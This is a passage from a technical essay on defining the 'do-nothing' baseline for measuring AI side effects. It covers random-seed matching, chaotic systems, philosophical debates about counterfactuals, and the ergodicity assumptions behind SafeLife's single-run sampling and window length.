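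A reasonable convention also cannot correct a wrong model of the environment. Oberst and Sontag tested their method on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A treatment policy learned from incomplete records was worse than the doctors' policy, but it looked better by two standard estimates and by the same-luck estimate. The method still helped find the mistake by picking out the 10% of patients who had died and who, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. For one of them, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood glucose, which the model had no data on, was dangerously low.

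### Reusing a simulator's random seed

A simulator's luck comes from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a fixed sequence of numbers that look random. Rerunning the simulator from the same seed, with an agent that takes only no-ops, appears to repeat the luck exactly. It may therefore seem that a programmer can answer the same-luck question without choosing any convention.

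Giving both runs the same random numbers works only if they use the numbers for the same purposes. Buffalo and colleagues use a simulation of two people who cannot infect each other to show how it can fail. The program uses the first random number, $R_1$, to decide whether person 1 becomes infected. If so, it uses $R_2$ to choose how long the infection takes to show, and $R_3$ to decide whether person 2 becomes infected. If a vaccine prevents person 1's infection, the program has no delay to choose, so it uses $R_2$ to decide whether person 2 becomes infected. Vaccinating person 1 can therefore change the outcome for person 2.

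The same thing can happen when the intervention does nothing. If the program draws a random number for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine worked, even a placebo shifts every later number by one place. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, point out that a purely beneficial vaccine can therefore appear to increase disease. The increase can occasionally be real, through something like chaos, but they say ordinary simulations exaggerate how often this happens. In a side-effects benchmark, the same fault would attribute changes to an agent merely because its actions altered the order in which the program used its random numbers.

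The remedy is to attach each random number to an event instead of a place in the sequence. Buffalo and colleagues compute each number from the seed and a label such as "infection, person 2", so the event gets the same number whatever happened earlier. Klein and colleagues use a separate sequence for each kind of decision, move each sequence to a set position at every time step, and give every simulated person a fixed place in each sequence. On a SafeLife board with spawners, a programmer could compute each number from the seed, the cell's position and the step.

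Matching luck in this way can save a great deal of computing. For two outcomes $X$ and $Y$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

Suppose each of the two outcomes has a variance of 100. If their luck is independent, the difference between them has a variance of 200. If matching their luck gives them a correlation of 0.9, that variance falls to 20, and a researcher needs only a tenth as many runs for the same precision. Klein and colleagues found savings of more than tenfold in some of their applications.

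However, the modeller still has to choose between conventions, this time for labelling which events in the two runs count as the same. Buffalo and colleagues imagine a patient with a clinic appointment. In one run an infectious nurse attends, and in the other an equally infectious colleague takes over. If the random number is attached to the appointment, the patient has the same number in both runs. If it is attached to the pair of people, the second run needs a new number, and there is no same-luck answer for that patient. Buffalo and colleagues regard the choice of label as a substantive assumption that no program can make for the modeller.

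These problems don't affect the fresh-draw question. Buffalo and colleagues stress that running an ordinary generator with many independent seeds gives the correct distribution for each scenario separately.

### Inferring the luck in a chaotic system

Outside a simulator, nobody has a record of the random numbers, so abduction has to work from imperfect observations. *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues, 2025) tries this with three sets of equations. The first two, Lorenz's 1963 model of convection and the simpler Rössler model, are chaotic and have three variables each. The third is logistic growth, in which a population rises and then levels off. Unlike the logistic map, it is not chaotic.

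They simulated each system with random disturbances at every step and recorded it with measurement errors. From those records they estimated the true states, the parameters of the equations and the disturbances. They then computed how the run would have gone from a different start with the same estimated disturbances. They shifted one variable by $10^{-4}$ in the two chaotic models and raised the starting population from 10 to 20 in the growth model.

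The computed paths for the Lorenz model left the reference path near step 500 when Aalaila and colleagues used the true parameters, near step 300 when they used estimated parameters, and near step 10 when they sampled parameters from the range the data allowed. The Rössler paths also diverged. The growth model stayed close to its reference with true or estimated parameters, and even with sampled ones it settled down by about step 1,000.

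In all of these cases, the actual path was estimated well, but this does not guarantee a good estimate of the alternative path. The estimates of the actual path were probably good because each new observation corrects errors before they can grow. Nobody can observe the alternative path, so errors in its estimate go uncorrected, and in a chaotic system they grow at the rate given by the Lyapunov exponent.

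The exact step numbers are harder to interpret because Aalaila and colleagues computed the reference path from the shifted start with deterministic equations, without random disturbances. The true same-luck path would have included the disturbances that actually occurred. In a chaotic model, even a path computed with every disturbance recovered perfectly would have diverged from this reference. Step 500 is therefore not a measure of how long a same-luck answer stays reliable. The fall from 500 to 300 to 10 is more informative, since the reference was the same each time, and it suggests that uncertainty about the parameters causes much of the error. Measuring how much would require a reference path that includes the real disturbances.

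The two questions can also have opposite answers when the environment is chaotic. *Causation Beyond Manipulation* (Park, 2023) shows this with the baker's map. Each step of the map stretches a square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle, and puts the right half on top of the left. Whether a point ends up in the top half after $n$ steps depends only on the $n$th binary digit of its starting horizontal position. After 2 steps, the starting positions that lead to the top half form stripes a quarter of the square wide, and someone could choose a start in one of them. After 11 steps, the stripes are only 1/2,048 of the square wide. A push less precise than that can still change where the point ends up, but it leaves the chance of the top half at about 50%.

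Park applies this to the butterfly whose flap leads to a tornado weeks later. The flap does not change the probability of a tornado, so a fresh-draw comparison shows no effect. But tornadoes are rare, so if one did follow the flap, it almost certainly would not have happened without the flap, and a same-luck comparison shows the tornado as an effect. Park concludes that it is indeterminate whether the flap caused the tornado. The question of what would have happened without the flap also has a definite answer only if "without the flap" specifies one exact starting state, since a slightly different way of not flapping could have led to different weather.

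### Is there a fact about what would have happened?

Structural causal models assume that some value of the noise determines what would have happened under every action. Philosophers disagree about whether any such fact exists when an outcome is truly random.

Robert Stalnaker accepts conditional excluded middle, the principle that under any supposition, a given thing either would have happened or would not have. For example, if a coin had been tossed, either it would have landed heads or it would not have. On his theory, a counterfactual is about the single possible world most like ours among those where the supposition is true. If several worlds are equally similar to ours, it can be indeterminate which one counts, but the either-or statement is still true.

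David Lewis rejected the principle. In his theory, "it would have landed heads" is true only if the coin lands heads in all of the most similar worlds. If it lands heads in some and tails in others, "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false, and we can truly say only that it might have landed either way.

In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek discusses two stories by Stalnaker. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a coin, but a thief takes it before they see the result. Tweedledee is sure that it landed heads and Tweedledum that it landed tails, and one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker says that neither is right unless some fact makes him right. Hájek goes further and says that both are wrong, because a chance process that never took place has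 no result for them to be right about.

Hájek argues that even a very high chance of an outcome is not enough to justify saying that it would happen. His example is a coin with a one-in-a-million chance of landing tails. If the high chance of heads justifies saying that the coin would land heads if tossed, then we should say the same of each toss in a series of 100 million. Together these claims imply that every toss in the series would land heads. But the chance of that is only about $4\times10^{-44}$, so by the same standard we should say that it would not happen. Any required chance below 1 leads to the same contradiction if the series is long enough.

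Hájek then argues that nearly everything is slightly chancy. According to quantum mechanics, a billiard ball has a tiny chance of passing through another one. "If the robot had done nothing, the vase would still be whole" would then be false, like most counterfactuals people use. Hájek thinks we may still assert such sentences, since something close to them is true. Boylan notes in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism* that Hájek's argument does not count against the claim that the vase would almost certainly still be whole.

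One reply is to posit facts of the kind that Hájek says do not exist. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, proposes facts about what would have happened that cannot be explained in terms of anything else and that nobody can observe. In *Contra counterfactism*, Hájek attributes to several authors the view that, for any supposition, there is one complete world that would have been actual if the supposition had been true. He objects that this view adds far too much to our picture of reality and leads to a new kind of scepticism about counterfactuals. Such facts would be of little practical help in measuring side effects, because they would make either model A or model B true, but no experiment could reveal which.

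Boylan instead objects to the consequences of Hájek's view. Suppose you have dropped a plate, and I know it will smash but did not see which hand it fell from. Then I also know that either you did not drop it with your left hand or it will smash. Since it may have been your left hand for all I know, I can infer that if you dropped it with your left hand, it will smash. But there is a tiny chance that it will not smash, and if tiny chances make "would" statements false, they seem to make this "if" statement false too. I cannot know something false, so I never knew that the plate would smash. The same reasoning would rule out most of our knowledge of the future. Boylan finds this unacceptable and concludes that many ordinary counterfactuals are both true and known.

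We can also ask how confident we should be in such statements, rather than whether they are simply true. Hájek (2014) describes Dorothy Edgington's view that our confidence in a conditional should follow the conditional probability of the result on the supposition. This suits a do-nothing baseline well, because the designer needs a probability for each possible state and does not have to say which one would have occurred.

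A separate difficulty concerns how Lewis ranked worlds by similarity. His ordering gives most weight to avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, then to matching actual history exactly over as large a region as possible, and then to avoiding small violations. For the counterfactual in which an agent does nothing, this is supposed to select a world with the same past as ours until a tiny violation stops the agent from acting, after which the ordinary laws hold. A simulator does much the same when it copies a state, replaces an action with a no-op and runs forward.

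Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that the ordering often fails to select such a world. Dohrn explains the argument with an example in which someone cracks an egg into a pan at 8:00 and the egg is cooking at 8:05. Lewis thought that a world without the cracking could match ours exactly afterwards only through a large violation of law, because the cracking leaves so many traces. Elga starts with the state at 8:05 and follows the laws backwards. In reverse, the egg has to uncook itself and leap back into its shell, which requires every particle to move in exactly the right way. A tiny change to the state at 8:05 ruins this coordination, so the egg stays in the pan as we go further back.

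That gives a world in which nobody cracked the egg at 8:00, but which matches ours perfectly after 8:05 at the cost of one small violation. Lewis's ordering cannot rule this world out as the most similar to ours. If it were the most similar, cracking the egg would have made no difference to anything after 8:05. Elga's thesis, *Counterfactuals, Dispositions, and Conscious Experience* (2001), traces the problem to the extreme sensitivity of such processes to small changes in their final conditions, which is sensitive dependence running backwards in time. A designer can avoid the problem by stipulating that the do-nothing world shares the actual past and runs forward from there, but must still decide how to treat chance.

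### Four readings of the do-nothing state

Suppose 10,000 leaves fall into a courtyard, each with an equal chance of landing to the left or the right of a path. A robot with a fan blows 100 of them over the wall before they land and does not affect the others. "The courtyard as it would have been without the robot" could mean any of four things.

The counterfactual could mean one exact state, a list of which side each of the 10,000 leaves would have landed on. We can compute this list if the environment is deterministic and we know its exact starting state, or if a simulator ties its random numbers to events. If how a leaf lands is truly random, the list exists only if there are facts of the kind Stefánsson proposes.

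The counterfactual could mean a distribution given the observed luck. The 9,900 leaves that landed keep their places, and only the 100 lost leaves are uncertain. An idle robot does not deviate from this baseline, because all the leaves keep their places. But the baseline depends on model A's assumption that the other leaves would have fallen just as they did, which the transition probabilities alone do not justify.

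The counterfactual could mean a distribution over fresh draws, in which all 10,000 leaves fall again. This requires only the transition probabilities, and SafeLife's inaction distribution is an example. But any two draws differ in the positions of about 5,000 leaves, so the comparison has to use the whole distribution.

Finally, the counterfactual could mean a summary value that nearly all draws share. The number of leaves on the left is between 4,800 and 5,200 in more than 99.99% of draws, so about half the leaves would almost certainly have been there. Hájek's argument doesn't refute that claim. This gives us nearly a single baseline value, but only for the summary the designer chose. A robot that moved every leaf to the opposite side would hardly change the number on the left.

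## Sampling the do-nothing distribution from a single run

SafeLife estimates the distribution over fresh draws by following one long do-nothing run and treating its successive states as though they came from many separate runs. This takes less computation than the obvious method of running the environment many times without the agent and recording where each run ends up. The single-run method works only if the environment meets certain conditions.

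### The board and its patterns

A SafeLife benchmark level is a 26 by 26 grid of cells. The edges wrap around, so a pattern that leaves on the right comes back on the left. Live cells follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours and otherwise dies. All the cells update at once.

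Some patterns never change under these rules. In a 2-by-2 block, every live cell has three live neighbours and no dead cell has more than two, so no cell is born or dies. Other patterns repeat, such as the blinker, a row of three live cells that alternates between horizontal and vertical. A glider is a group of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid.

The agent has nine actions. It can move in four directions, create or destroy a live cell on any of its four sides, or do nothing. In some levels it earns three points for each live cell it adds to a blue goal square. In others it earns one point for each red cell it removes, and in the rest it only has to reach the exit. Wainwright and Eckersley also made each new cell take the majority colour of the cells that produced it, which helps to separate what grew out of an existing pattern from what the agent built.

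The task reward ignores green and yellow cells, and the benchmark uses the green ones to test for side effects. Green patterns are fragile. *Introducing SafeLife*, Partnership on AI's announcement of its benchmark, reports that a green oscillator either collapses or grows chaotically after an agent walks through it. Yellow patterns grow from spawners, which add live cells beside themselves at random on every step, so the patterns recover if the agent disturbs them. *SafeLife*, the organisation's later page on the benchmark, notes that destroying the spawner itself causes a lasting change. Level designers can fence a spawner in with a wall at every third cell, because new life needs three live neighbours and so cannot form outside the fence.

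*Safety benchmarks for reinforcement learning*, the documentation published with the code on PyPI, explains why an exact comparison would be useless here. Interfering with either kind of pattern permanently changes how it evolves. But a disturbed yellow pattern only becomes a slightly different random pattern, while a disturbed green one tends to disappear. A useful baseline has to detect the loss of the green pattern while ignoring the change to the yellow one.

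### The procedure step by step

Suppose the agent's run ends after $t$ steps. SafeLife then does the following:

1. It copies the starting board and advances the copy $t$ steps without the agent.
2. It advances the copy another $n=1000$ steps and records every state.
3. It goes back to the board the agent left behind, advances that board 1,000 steps with no further actions, and records every state.

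For a run of 200 steps, both sets of records cover steps 201 to 1,200. Wainwright and Eckersley treat the first set as a sample from the inaction distribution and the second as a sample from the corresponding distribution for the agent. From each set they compute how often each position $x$ on the board contains each type of cell $\alpha$:

$$\rho_\alpha(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s_{t+k}(x)=\alpha].$$

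The bracketed term is 1 if the cell at $x$ has type $\alpha$ at that step and 0 otherwise, so $\rho_\alpha(x)$ is the fraction of recorded states in which the cell has type $\alpha$. A distance formula then turns the differences between the two sets of fractions into a side-effect score.

The averaging keeps a shift in a blinker's timing from counting as a difference. A blinker's middle cell is always alive, and each of the four cells that share an edge with it is alive on every second step. Over 1,000 steps, the fractions are 1 for the middle cell and 0.5 for the other four. If the agent delayed the blinker by one step, a comparison of single states would show four cells out of place, although the blinker is intact. The fractions are the same with or without the delay, so SafeLife's comparison gives a difference of zero.

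The copy contains no agent, which in SafeLife differs from containing an idle one. The agent freezes the eight cells around it, because otherwise a single cell it created would die of isolation before it could add a second. Frozen cells cannot come alive or die, so even an idle agent would affect any pattern that reached it. Wainwright and Eckersley define the baseline as what would have happened had the agent taken no actions. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, describe it as the case in which the agent never existed. The second description better fits a run without agent interaction.

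### Time averages and ensemble averages

The fraction $\rho_\alpha(x)$ is a time average, an average over many moments of one run. The inaction distribution at step $t$ requires an ensemble average, an average over many separate runs at the same moment. One could estimate it directly by making 1,000 copies of the starting board, giving each its own random numbers, advancing them all $t$ steps, and counting the copies in which the cell at $x$ is alive. For $t=500$ this takes 500,000 simulation steps, compared with 1,500 for the single run.

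The two averages can agree only if there is some fixed distribution for the time average to settle on. A stationary distribution is a distribution over states that the dynamics leave unchanged. If $\pi(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ and $p(s'|s)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ when the agent does nothing, then $\pi$ is stationary if

$$\pi(s')=\sum_s\pi(s)\,p(s'|s)\quad\text{for every state }s'.$$

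As a simplified model of a cell near a spawner, suppose that a dead cell comes alive with probability 0.1 at each step and a live one dies with probability 0.3. If there are many such cells and a quarter of them are alive, then at the next step $0.75\times0.1=0.075$ of all the cells come alive and $0.25\times0.3=0.075$ die. A quarter are still alive, so the distribution stays the same even though individual cells keep changing.

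Physicists had treated the two kinds of average as equal for about sixty years before mathematicians worked out when this was justified. *Ergodic theorem, ergodic theory, and statistical mechanics* (Moore, 2015) describes how George Birkhoff and John von Neumann published theorems on the question almost simultaneously, in 1931 and 1932. Birkhoff's is more useful here because it concerns individual runs.

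In words, Birkhoff's theorem says that if a deterministic rule leaves a distribution $\pi$ unchanged, then the time average of any quantity with a finite mean settles down to some value for almost every starting state. If the system is also ergodic, this value is the same for almost every start, and it equals the ensemble average over $\pi$. In symbols, if the rule $T$ takes each state to the next and $f$ is the quantity to be averaged, then for an ergodic system

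$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}f(T^k s)=\int f\,d\pi\quad\text{for almost every }s.$$

Ergodic here means that the states cannot be divided into two groups, each with positive probability under $\pi$, such that a run starting in one group never enters the other. Otherwise, a run would only sample its own group. *Ergodic theory*, a set of lecture notes, explains that under the theorem the time average always has a limit, but only ergodicity makes this limit a constant. Seeing the fractions in a single long run settle down is therefore no evidence that another run would settle on the same ones.

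The theorem has a counterpart for environments with chance in them. A Markov chain is a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state, and SafeLife without an agent is one. Suppose a chain has finitely many states and can get from any state to any other, a property called irreducibility. It then has exactly one stationary distribution $\pi$, and from every starting state, with probability 1,

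$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}f(s_k)=\sum_s\pi(s)f(s).$$

This guarantee is stronger than Birkhoff's because it holds from every starting state, but it still covers only time averages. For the probabilities at a single late step to approach $\pi$, the chain must also be aperiodic, meaning that it doesn't cycle through separate groups of states in a fixed order. A two-state chain that swaps states at every step, such as a blinker, is not aperiodic. It spends half its time in each state, so its time average agrees with $\pi$, but its starting state determines its state at every later step. Terminology varies, and *Random Walks*, another set of lecture notes, calls a chain ergodic only if it is both irreducible and aperiodic, which would exclude the blinker.

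### The logistic map's average

The stationary distribution of the logistic map, $x\to4x(1-x)$, is the density found earlier, which has an average of 1/2. The map is ergodic, so by Birkhoff's theorem the time average of a single run is also 1/2 for almost every start. From $x=0.2$, the first ten states are approximately 0.20, 0.64, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82, 0.59, 0.97, 0.11, 0.40 and 0.96. They average 0.59, and a longer run brings the average closer to 1/2.

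But a run that starts at 0 stays there and averages 0, just as the run from 3/4 described earlier averages 3/4. Infinitely many starting points are exceptions like these. For example, 1/2 goes to 1 and then to 0, and 1/4 goes to 3/4. Together they have probability zero under the stationary distribution, so a start drawn at random from it will almost surely avoid them.

This is reassuring if the start is a measured physical state, which will never be exactly 3/4. It is less reassuring for a simulator, because a designer can pick a start as special as 3/4 and reproduce it exactly. SafeLife's green patterns are special in this way, because the program that generates levels searches for arrangements in which no cell will change, such as a block. A random scattering of live cells would hardly ever stay still.

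The Markov chain theorem has no exceptional starts, but a SafeLife board does not satisfy its conditions either. A board has finitely many possible states, but it cannot get from every state to every other. For instance, a board with no live cells and no spawners stays empty. The theorem does apply within a set of states that a run never leaves once it has entered, and in which it can get from any state to any other. Every run on a finite board eventually enters such a set, and from then on its time average approaches the average over that set.

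Without a spawner, the board is deterministic and has a finite number of states, so a run must eventually repeat a state and then follow the same cycle forever. A still life is a cycle of length one, and a blinker is a cycle of length two. The long-run time average is the average over the cycle, which can be computed directly. With a spawner, one run is enough if all do-nothing runs from the same start end up in the same set of states. Otherwise, it misses part of the distribution.

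### What one window has to satisfy

*Revisions of the Phenomenological and Statistical Statements of the Second Law*, a paper on thermodynamics, gives the physicists' hypothesis in a form very close to SafeLife's procedure. *Revisions of the Phenomenological and Statistical Statements of the Second Law* equates the average of a quantity $X$ over the possible states at time $t$ with its average over a window of one run that begins at $t$:

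$$\sum_i p_i(t)X_i(t)\approx\frac{1}{\Delta t}\int_t^{t+\Delta t}X(t')\,dt'.$$

It adds that this applies only to stationary situations and may fail even in those. For SafeLife's window of 1,000 steps, the approximation relies on three assumptions.

One is that the distribution is stationary throughout the window. Suppose a green cell is alive for the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step window and then dies for good. SafeLife records it as alive 10% of the time, but its chance of being alive was not 10% at any step.

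Another assumption is that a single run visits every part of the distribution in the right proportions, which is ergodicity in the strict sense. Stationarity does not guarantee this. For example, if a coin toss before the window opens decides whether a region is empty or full, and the region never changes again, the distribution is stationary, with each outcome at 50%. But in any one run, the region is full either 0% or 100% of the time.

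The remaining assumption is that the window is long enough. The theorems concern infinitely long runs, and a real run may take a long time to visit the range of states it would eventually reach. The usual measure is the mixing time, the number of steps after which the distribution of states is close to the stationary one wherever the run started.

*Ergodic Theory of Markov and Related Processes*, an online notebook, uses linear algebra to explain why this distance shrinks. A stationary distribution is an eigenvector of the matrix of transition probabilities with eigenvalue 1, so the matrix leaves it unchanged. In well-behaved cases, any other starting distribution is the stationary one plus a combination of other eigenvectors, and each step multiplies each of these by its own eigenvalue. If those eigenvalues are all smaller than 1 in size, the extra parts shrink toward zero, and the largest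 of the eigenvalues determines how fast.

The cell that comes alive with probability 0.1 and dies with probability 0.3 has only one other eigenvalue, $1-0.1-0.3=0.6$. If $p_t$ is the probability that it is alive at step $t$, then

$$p_t-0.25=0.6^t\,(p_0-0.25).$$

If a cell is alive at the start, its probability of being alive is 0.75 above the long-run value. This gap falls below 0.01 after 9 steps, so the mixing time at that tolerance is 9 steps. If the cell instead comes alive with probability 0.01 and dies with probability 0.03, both ten times lower than before, it is still alive a quarter of the time in the long run, but the eigenvalue is 0.96 and the mixing time is 106 steps.

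The requirements on the window's length can conflict. A longer window gives the run more time to visit the range of possible states, but if conditions are slowly changing, it also includes more of that change.

### How many independent states a window contains

A thousand successive states usually contain less information than a thousand separate runs, because each state resembles the one before. Let $\rho_k$ be the correlation between values of a quantity $k$ steps apart, and let $\sigma^2$ be its variance. If the window is much longer than the time over which the correlations fade, the variance of the time average is approximately

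$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1+2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\rho_k\Big).$$

The average of $N$ independent values has variance $\sigma^2/N$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent values that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\rho_k}.$$

In the two-state model, the correlation falls by the same factor at each step, so $\rho_k=r^k$, where $r$ is the eigenvalue. The sum is then a geometric series, and the formula simplifies to

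$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}.$$

For the faster cell, $r=0.6$, so 1,000 states give as much information as 250 independent ones. The standard error of the estimated fraction is about 0.027, so a typical estimate would fall between 0.22 and 0.28, when the true value is 0.25. For the slower cell, $r=0.96$, so 1,000 states give only as much information as about 20 independent ones. The standard error rises to about 0.10, and a typical estimate would fall between 0.15 and 0.35. For this cell, matching the precision of 1,000 independent runs would take a window of 49,000 steps.

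In the logistic map, each state determines the next exactly, yet the correlation between $x_t$ and $x_{t+k}$ is zero for every $k$ of 1 or more. This is because the change of coordinates used earlier turns successive states into cosine waves of doubling frequency, which are uncorrelated. Strong chaos therefore makes long-run averages easier to estimate here, even though it makes the state at a particular step impossible to predict. A run of 1,000 states estimates the average as precisely as 1,000 independent draws would, with a standard error of about 0.011.

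How many states the window needs also depends on what the designer wants to estimate. Even if each cell could only be alive or dead, a board of 676 cells would have $2^{676}$ possible states, or about $3\times10^{203}$. Wainwright and Eckersley note that nearly every state a run visits in a stochastic level is unique, so no window could show how likely each whole board is. SafeLife needs only the frequency of each cell type at each position, which takes far fewer states to estimate. Rare events are harder to capture, since even 1,000 independent states have a 37% chance of missing an event that occurs in one state out of a thousand.

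### The case for a single run in SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley assume only that the dynamics without the agent are "approximately ergodic". They think SafeLife easily meets this requirement, because its patterns tend to settle, repeat, or regrow within far fewer than 1,000 steps. In the terms used above, a settled pattern gives a stationary distribution, and a pattern that regrows quickly has a short mixing time. Wainwright and Eckersley call still lifes and oscillators "trivially ergodic", which is right in the sense that a window of 1,000 steps contains many repeats of a short cycle.

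They also rely on the small size of the board. On an infinite grid, the Game of Life allows structures such as puffers and rakes, which travel indefinitely and leave new patterns behind. A run containing one would never settle into a stationary distribution. Such structures are rare, and a 26 by 26 board is too small for them to keep travelling.

A lone glider shows the effect of board size. It moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so on a 26-by-26 board with wrapped edges it returns to its starting point after 104 steps. A window of 1,000 steps covers more than nine circuits, so the recorded fractions are close to the true long-run ones. On a board 2,600 cells wide, one circuit would take 10,400 steps, and the same window would cover less than a tenth of the glider's path. On an infinite grid the glider would never return, so the long-run average would be zero everywhere.

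This defence is an argument about typical patterns. Wainwright and Eckersley do not give a mixing time for any of their boards, and they say that whether 1,000 states are enough depends on the environment, how far it departs from ergodicity and the quantity being estimated. They do report that on stochastic levels, two do-nothing samples differ somewhat even though no agent acted in either, and that this difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the sample size $n$ grows.

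That is fairly good evidence that separate runs settle into the same long-run behaviour, because otherwise part of the difference between them would remain however long the windows were. It does not show that successive states are independent, since correlated states also give errors that fall as $1/\sqrt{n}$ once the window is long enough. Wainwright and Eckersley describe stochastic settings in general, not level by level, so a few boards that behaved differently could easily go unnoticed.

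The argument is also easier to make for the do-nothing run than for the run with the agent. A green still life is settled from the first step, so without the agent all 1,000 records of it are identical. If the agent disturbs it just before leaving, the damaged pattern is still changing when the sampling window begins. Agents that were trained, without a penalty, to remove red cells from static boards finished in 69 steps on average, which leaves little time for anything they disturbed to settle. Wainwright and Eckersley state their assumption only for the dynamics without the agent's interference, but the procedure also requires the agent's effects to settle early in the window.

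### The long run after step $t$, or the spread at step $t$

Wainwright and Eckersley introduce the window to approximate the distribution of states that inaction could have produced at time $t$. Strictly, the window estimates the long-run behaviour after time $t$. The two are the same only if the do-nothing distribution has become stationary by then.

Suppose the faster of the two model cells is dead at the start and the agent's run lasts only two steps. The chance that the cell would be alive at step 2 without the agent is $0.25\times(1-0.6^2)=0.16$, but a window that opens at step 2 will give about 0.25. If the run had lasted 20 steps, the two figures would agree to within 0.0001. For four of the cells in a blinker, they never agree, however long the run, because the chance that each is alive at step $t$ is either 0 or 1, while the window gives 0.5.

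Other descriptions of the benchmark fit the long-run reading better. Burden and colleagues say that the two samples represent future states of the board, and that a single final state may not capture an agent's eventual side effects. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020), co-written by one of SafeLife's creators, describes the window as a way to let the dynamics stabilise, because changes in a dynamic environment can grow for many steps after the run ends.

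The long-run reading has an advantage for a benchmark of side effects because it can capture damage that appears after the agent acts. Burden and colleagues give an example in which the agent places a grey cell next to a stable green structure, which breaks up a few steps later. If the run ended immediately after the agent placed the cell, a comparison at step $t$ would find the green structure intact, while the window would record its destruction. Knowing the inaction distribution at step $t$ perfectly would not reveal the damage, because the comparison would still take place before the structure broke up.

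The same feature means that temporary damage barely affects the score. If the agent clears a patch of yellow cells at the end of its run and the patch regrows in 20 steps, the gap lasts for only 2% of the window. Wainwright and Eckersley want this result because one set of levels tests whether an agent can tell short-term effects from lasting ones. But it builds into the baseline a judgement that temporary damage matters little. A robot that cut off a building's electricity for an hour would score almost as well as one that did nothing, provided the window covered the following six weeks.

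## When a single run gives the wrong baseline

The longer SafeLife's window is, the less temporary damage counts. If a designer kept lengthening the window, damage that the environment repairs on its own would eventually stop affecting the score. In a fully ergodic environment, this would include every side effect.

### How full ergodicity erases side effects

This argument is a derivation from the theorem for Markov chains, not a claim from the SafeLife paper. Suppose that, with no agent acting, the environment can get from any state to any other. The fraction of time a run spends in each state then approaches the stationary distribution $\pi$ wherever the run starts, as two online textbooks, QuantEcon's *Markov Chains* and *Limit behavior 2*, stress. The board that an agent leaves behind is just another starting state. The fractions that SafeLife records with and without the agent therefore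 approach the same limit:

$$\rho^{\text{idle}}_\alpha(x)\;\to\;\sum_s\pi(s)\,\mathbf{1}[s(x)=\alpha]\;\leftarrow\;\rho^{\text{agent}}_\alpha(x).$$

In a long enough window, an agent that had wrecked the whole board would score the same as one that had never moved.

Over a very long window, a side effect can show up only if the agent has moved the world into a region, meaning a set of states that the world cannot leave by itself and within which it can reach every state. *Ergodic Properties and Ergodic Limits*, a chapter of lecture notes, shows that the limit of a time average depends on which region the run is in. For SafeLife, each region must therefore be ergodic, so that one run is a fair sample, and the world must not move between regions by itself, so that damage stays visible. Wainwright and Eckersley's assumption is compatible with both requirements, because it covers only runs without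 the agent.

The benchmark's 100 navigation levels contain both kinds of damage. The agent has to reach the exit of a maze-like board, with green oscillators and yellow random patterns in its way. Partnership on AI explains that the agent disrupts any pattern it tries to walk through. The yellow patterns regrow, so the board returns to the region it was in and the recorded fractions hardly change, but nothing on the board rebuilds a green oscillator. Wainwright and Eckersley designed these levels to test foresight, since the agent's immediate effects on the two patterns are similar. The green pattern is also much easier to walk through, so an agent trained only to reach the exit has a reason to take the route that does lasting damage.

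*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) observes that much of reinforcement learning assumes ergodic environments, where an agent can recover from every mistake. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object that most physical systems don't satisfy this assumption, because they would break before the agent had explored much. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) likewise points to "fatal" states, which an agent can enter but never leave.

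But these works call an environment ergodic if some policy can get from any state to any other, so the agent may repair the damage itself. SafeLife's window contains no agent. If a robot knocks over a chair, the mistake is recoverable in the sense used for safe exploration, because the robot could pick the chair up again. The chair will not stand up by itself, though, so it would lie on the floor throughout a window without the robot.

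*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses another standard, under which an environment is recoverable if the best achievable long-run reward is the same from every state. An agent could destroy every green oscillator in such an environment, as long as the loss didn't affect its future rewards. The standard is therefore unsuitable for assessing side effects, which are mostly changes that don't affect the reward.

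### The broken vase and the length of the window

The world repairs many kinds of damage, but slowly. Suppose a robot breaks a vase, and at each later step there is a probability of 0.001 that somebody replaces it. Without the robot, the vase would have stayed whole. The chance that it is still broken after $k$ steps is $0.999^k$, so the average share of an $n$-step window in which it is broken is

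$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}0.999^k=\frac{1-0.999^n}{0.001\,n}.$$

The table compares the vase with a patch of trampled grass, which recovers with probability 0.1 per step, and with permanent damage.

| Steps in window | Trampled grass | Broken vase | Permanent damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

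With a window of 100 steps, the broken vase is almost indistinguishable from permanent damage, but with 10,000 steps it looks as minor as the grass did with 100. The robot did the same thing in every row, so how serious the breakage looks depends on the window the designer chooses. No single length suits every effect, because a window long enough to separate the vase from permanent damage makes the effect on the grass look negligible.

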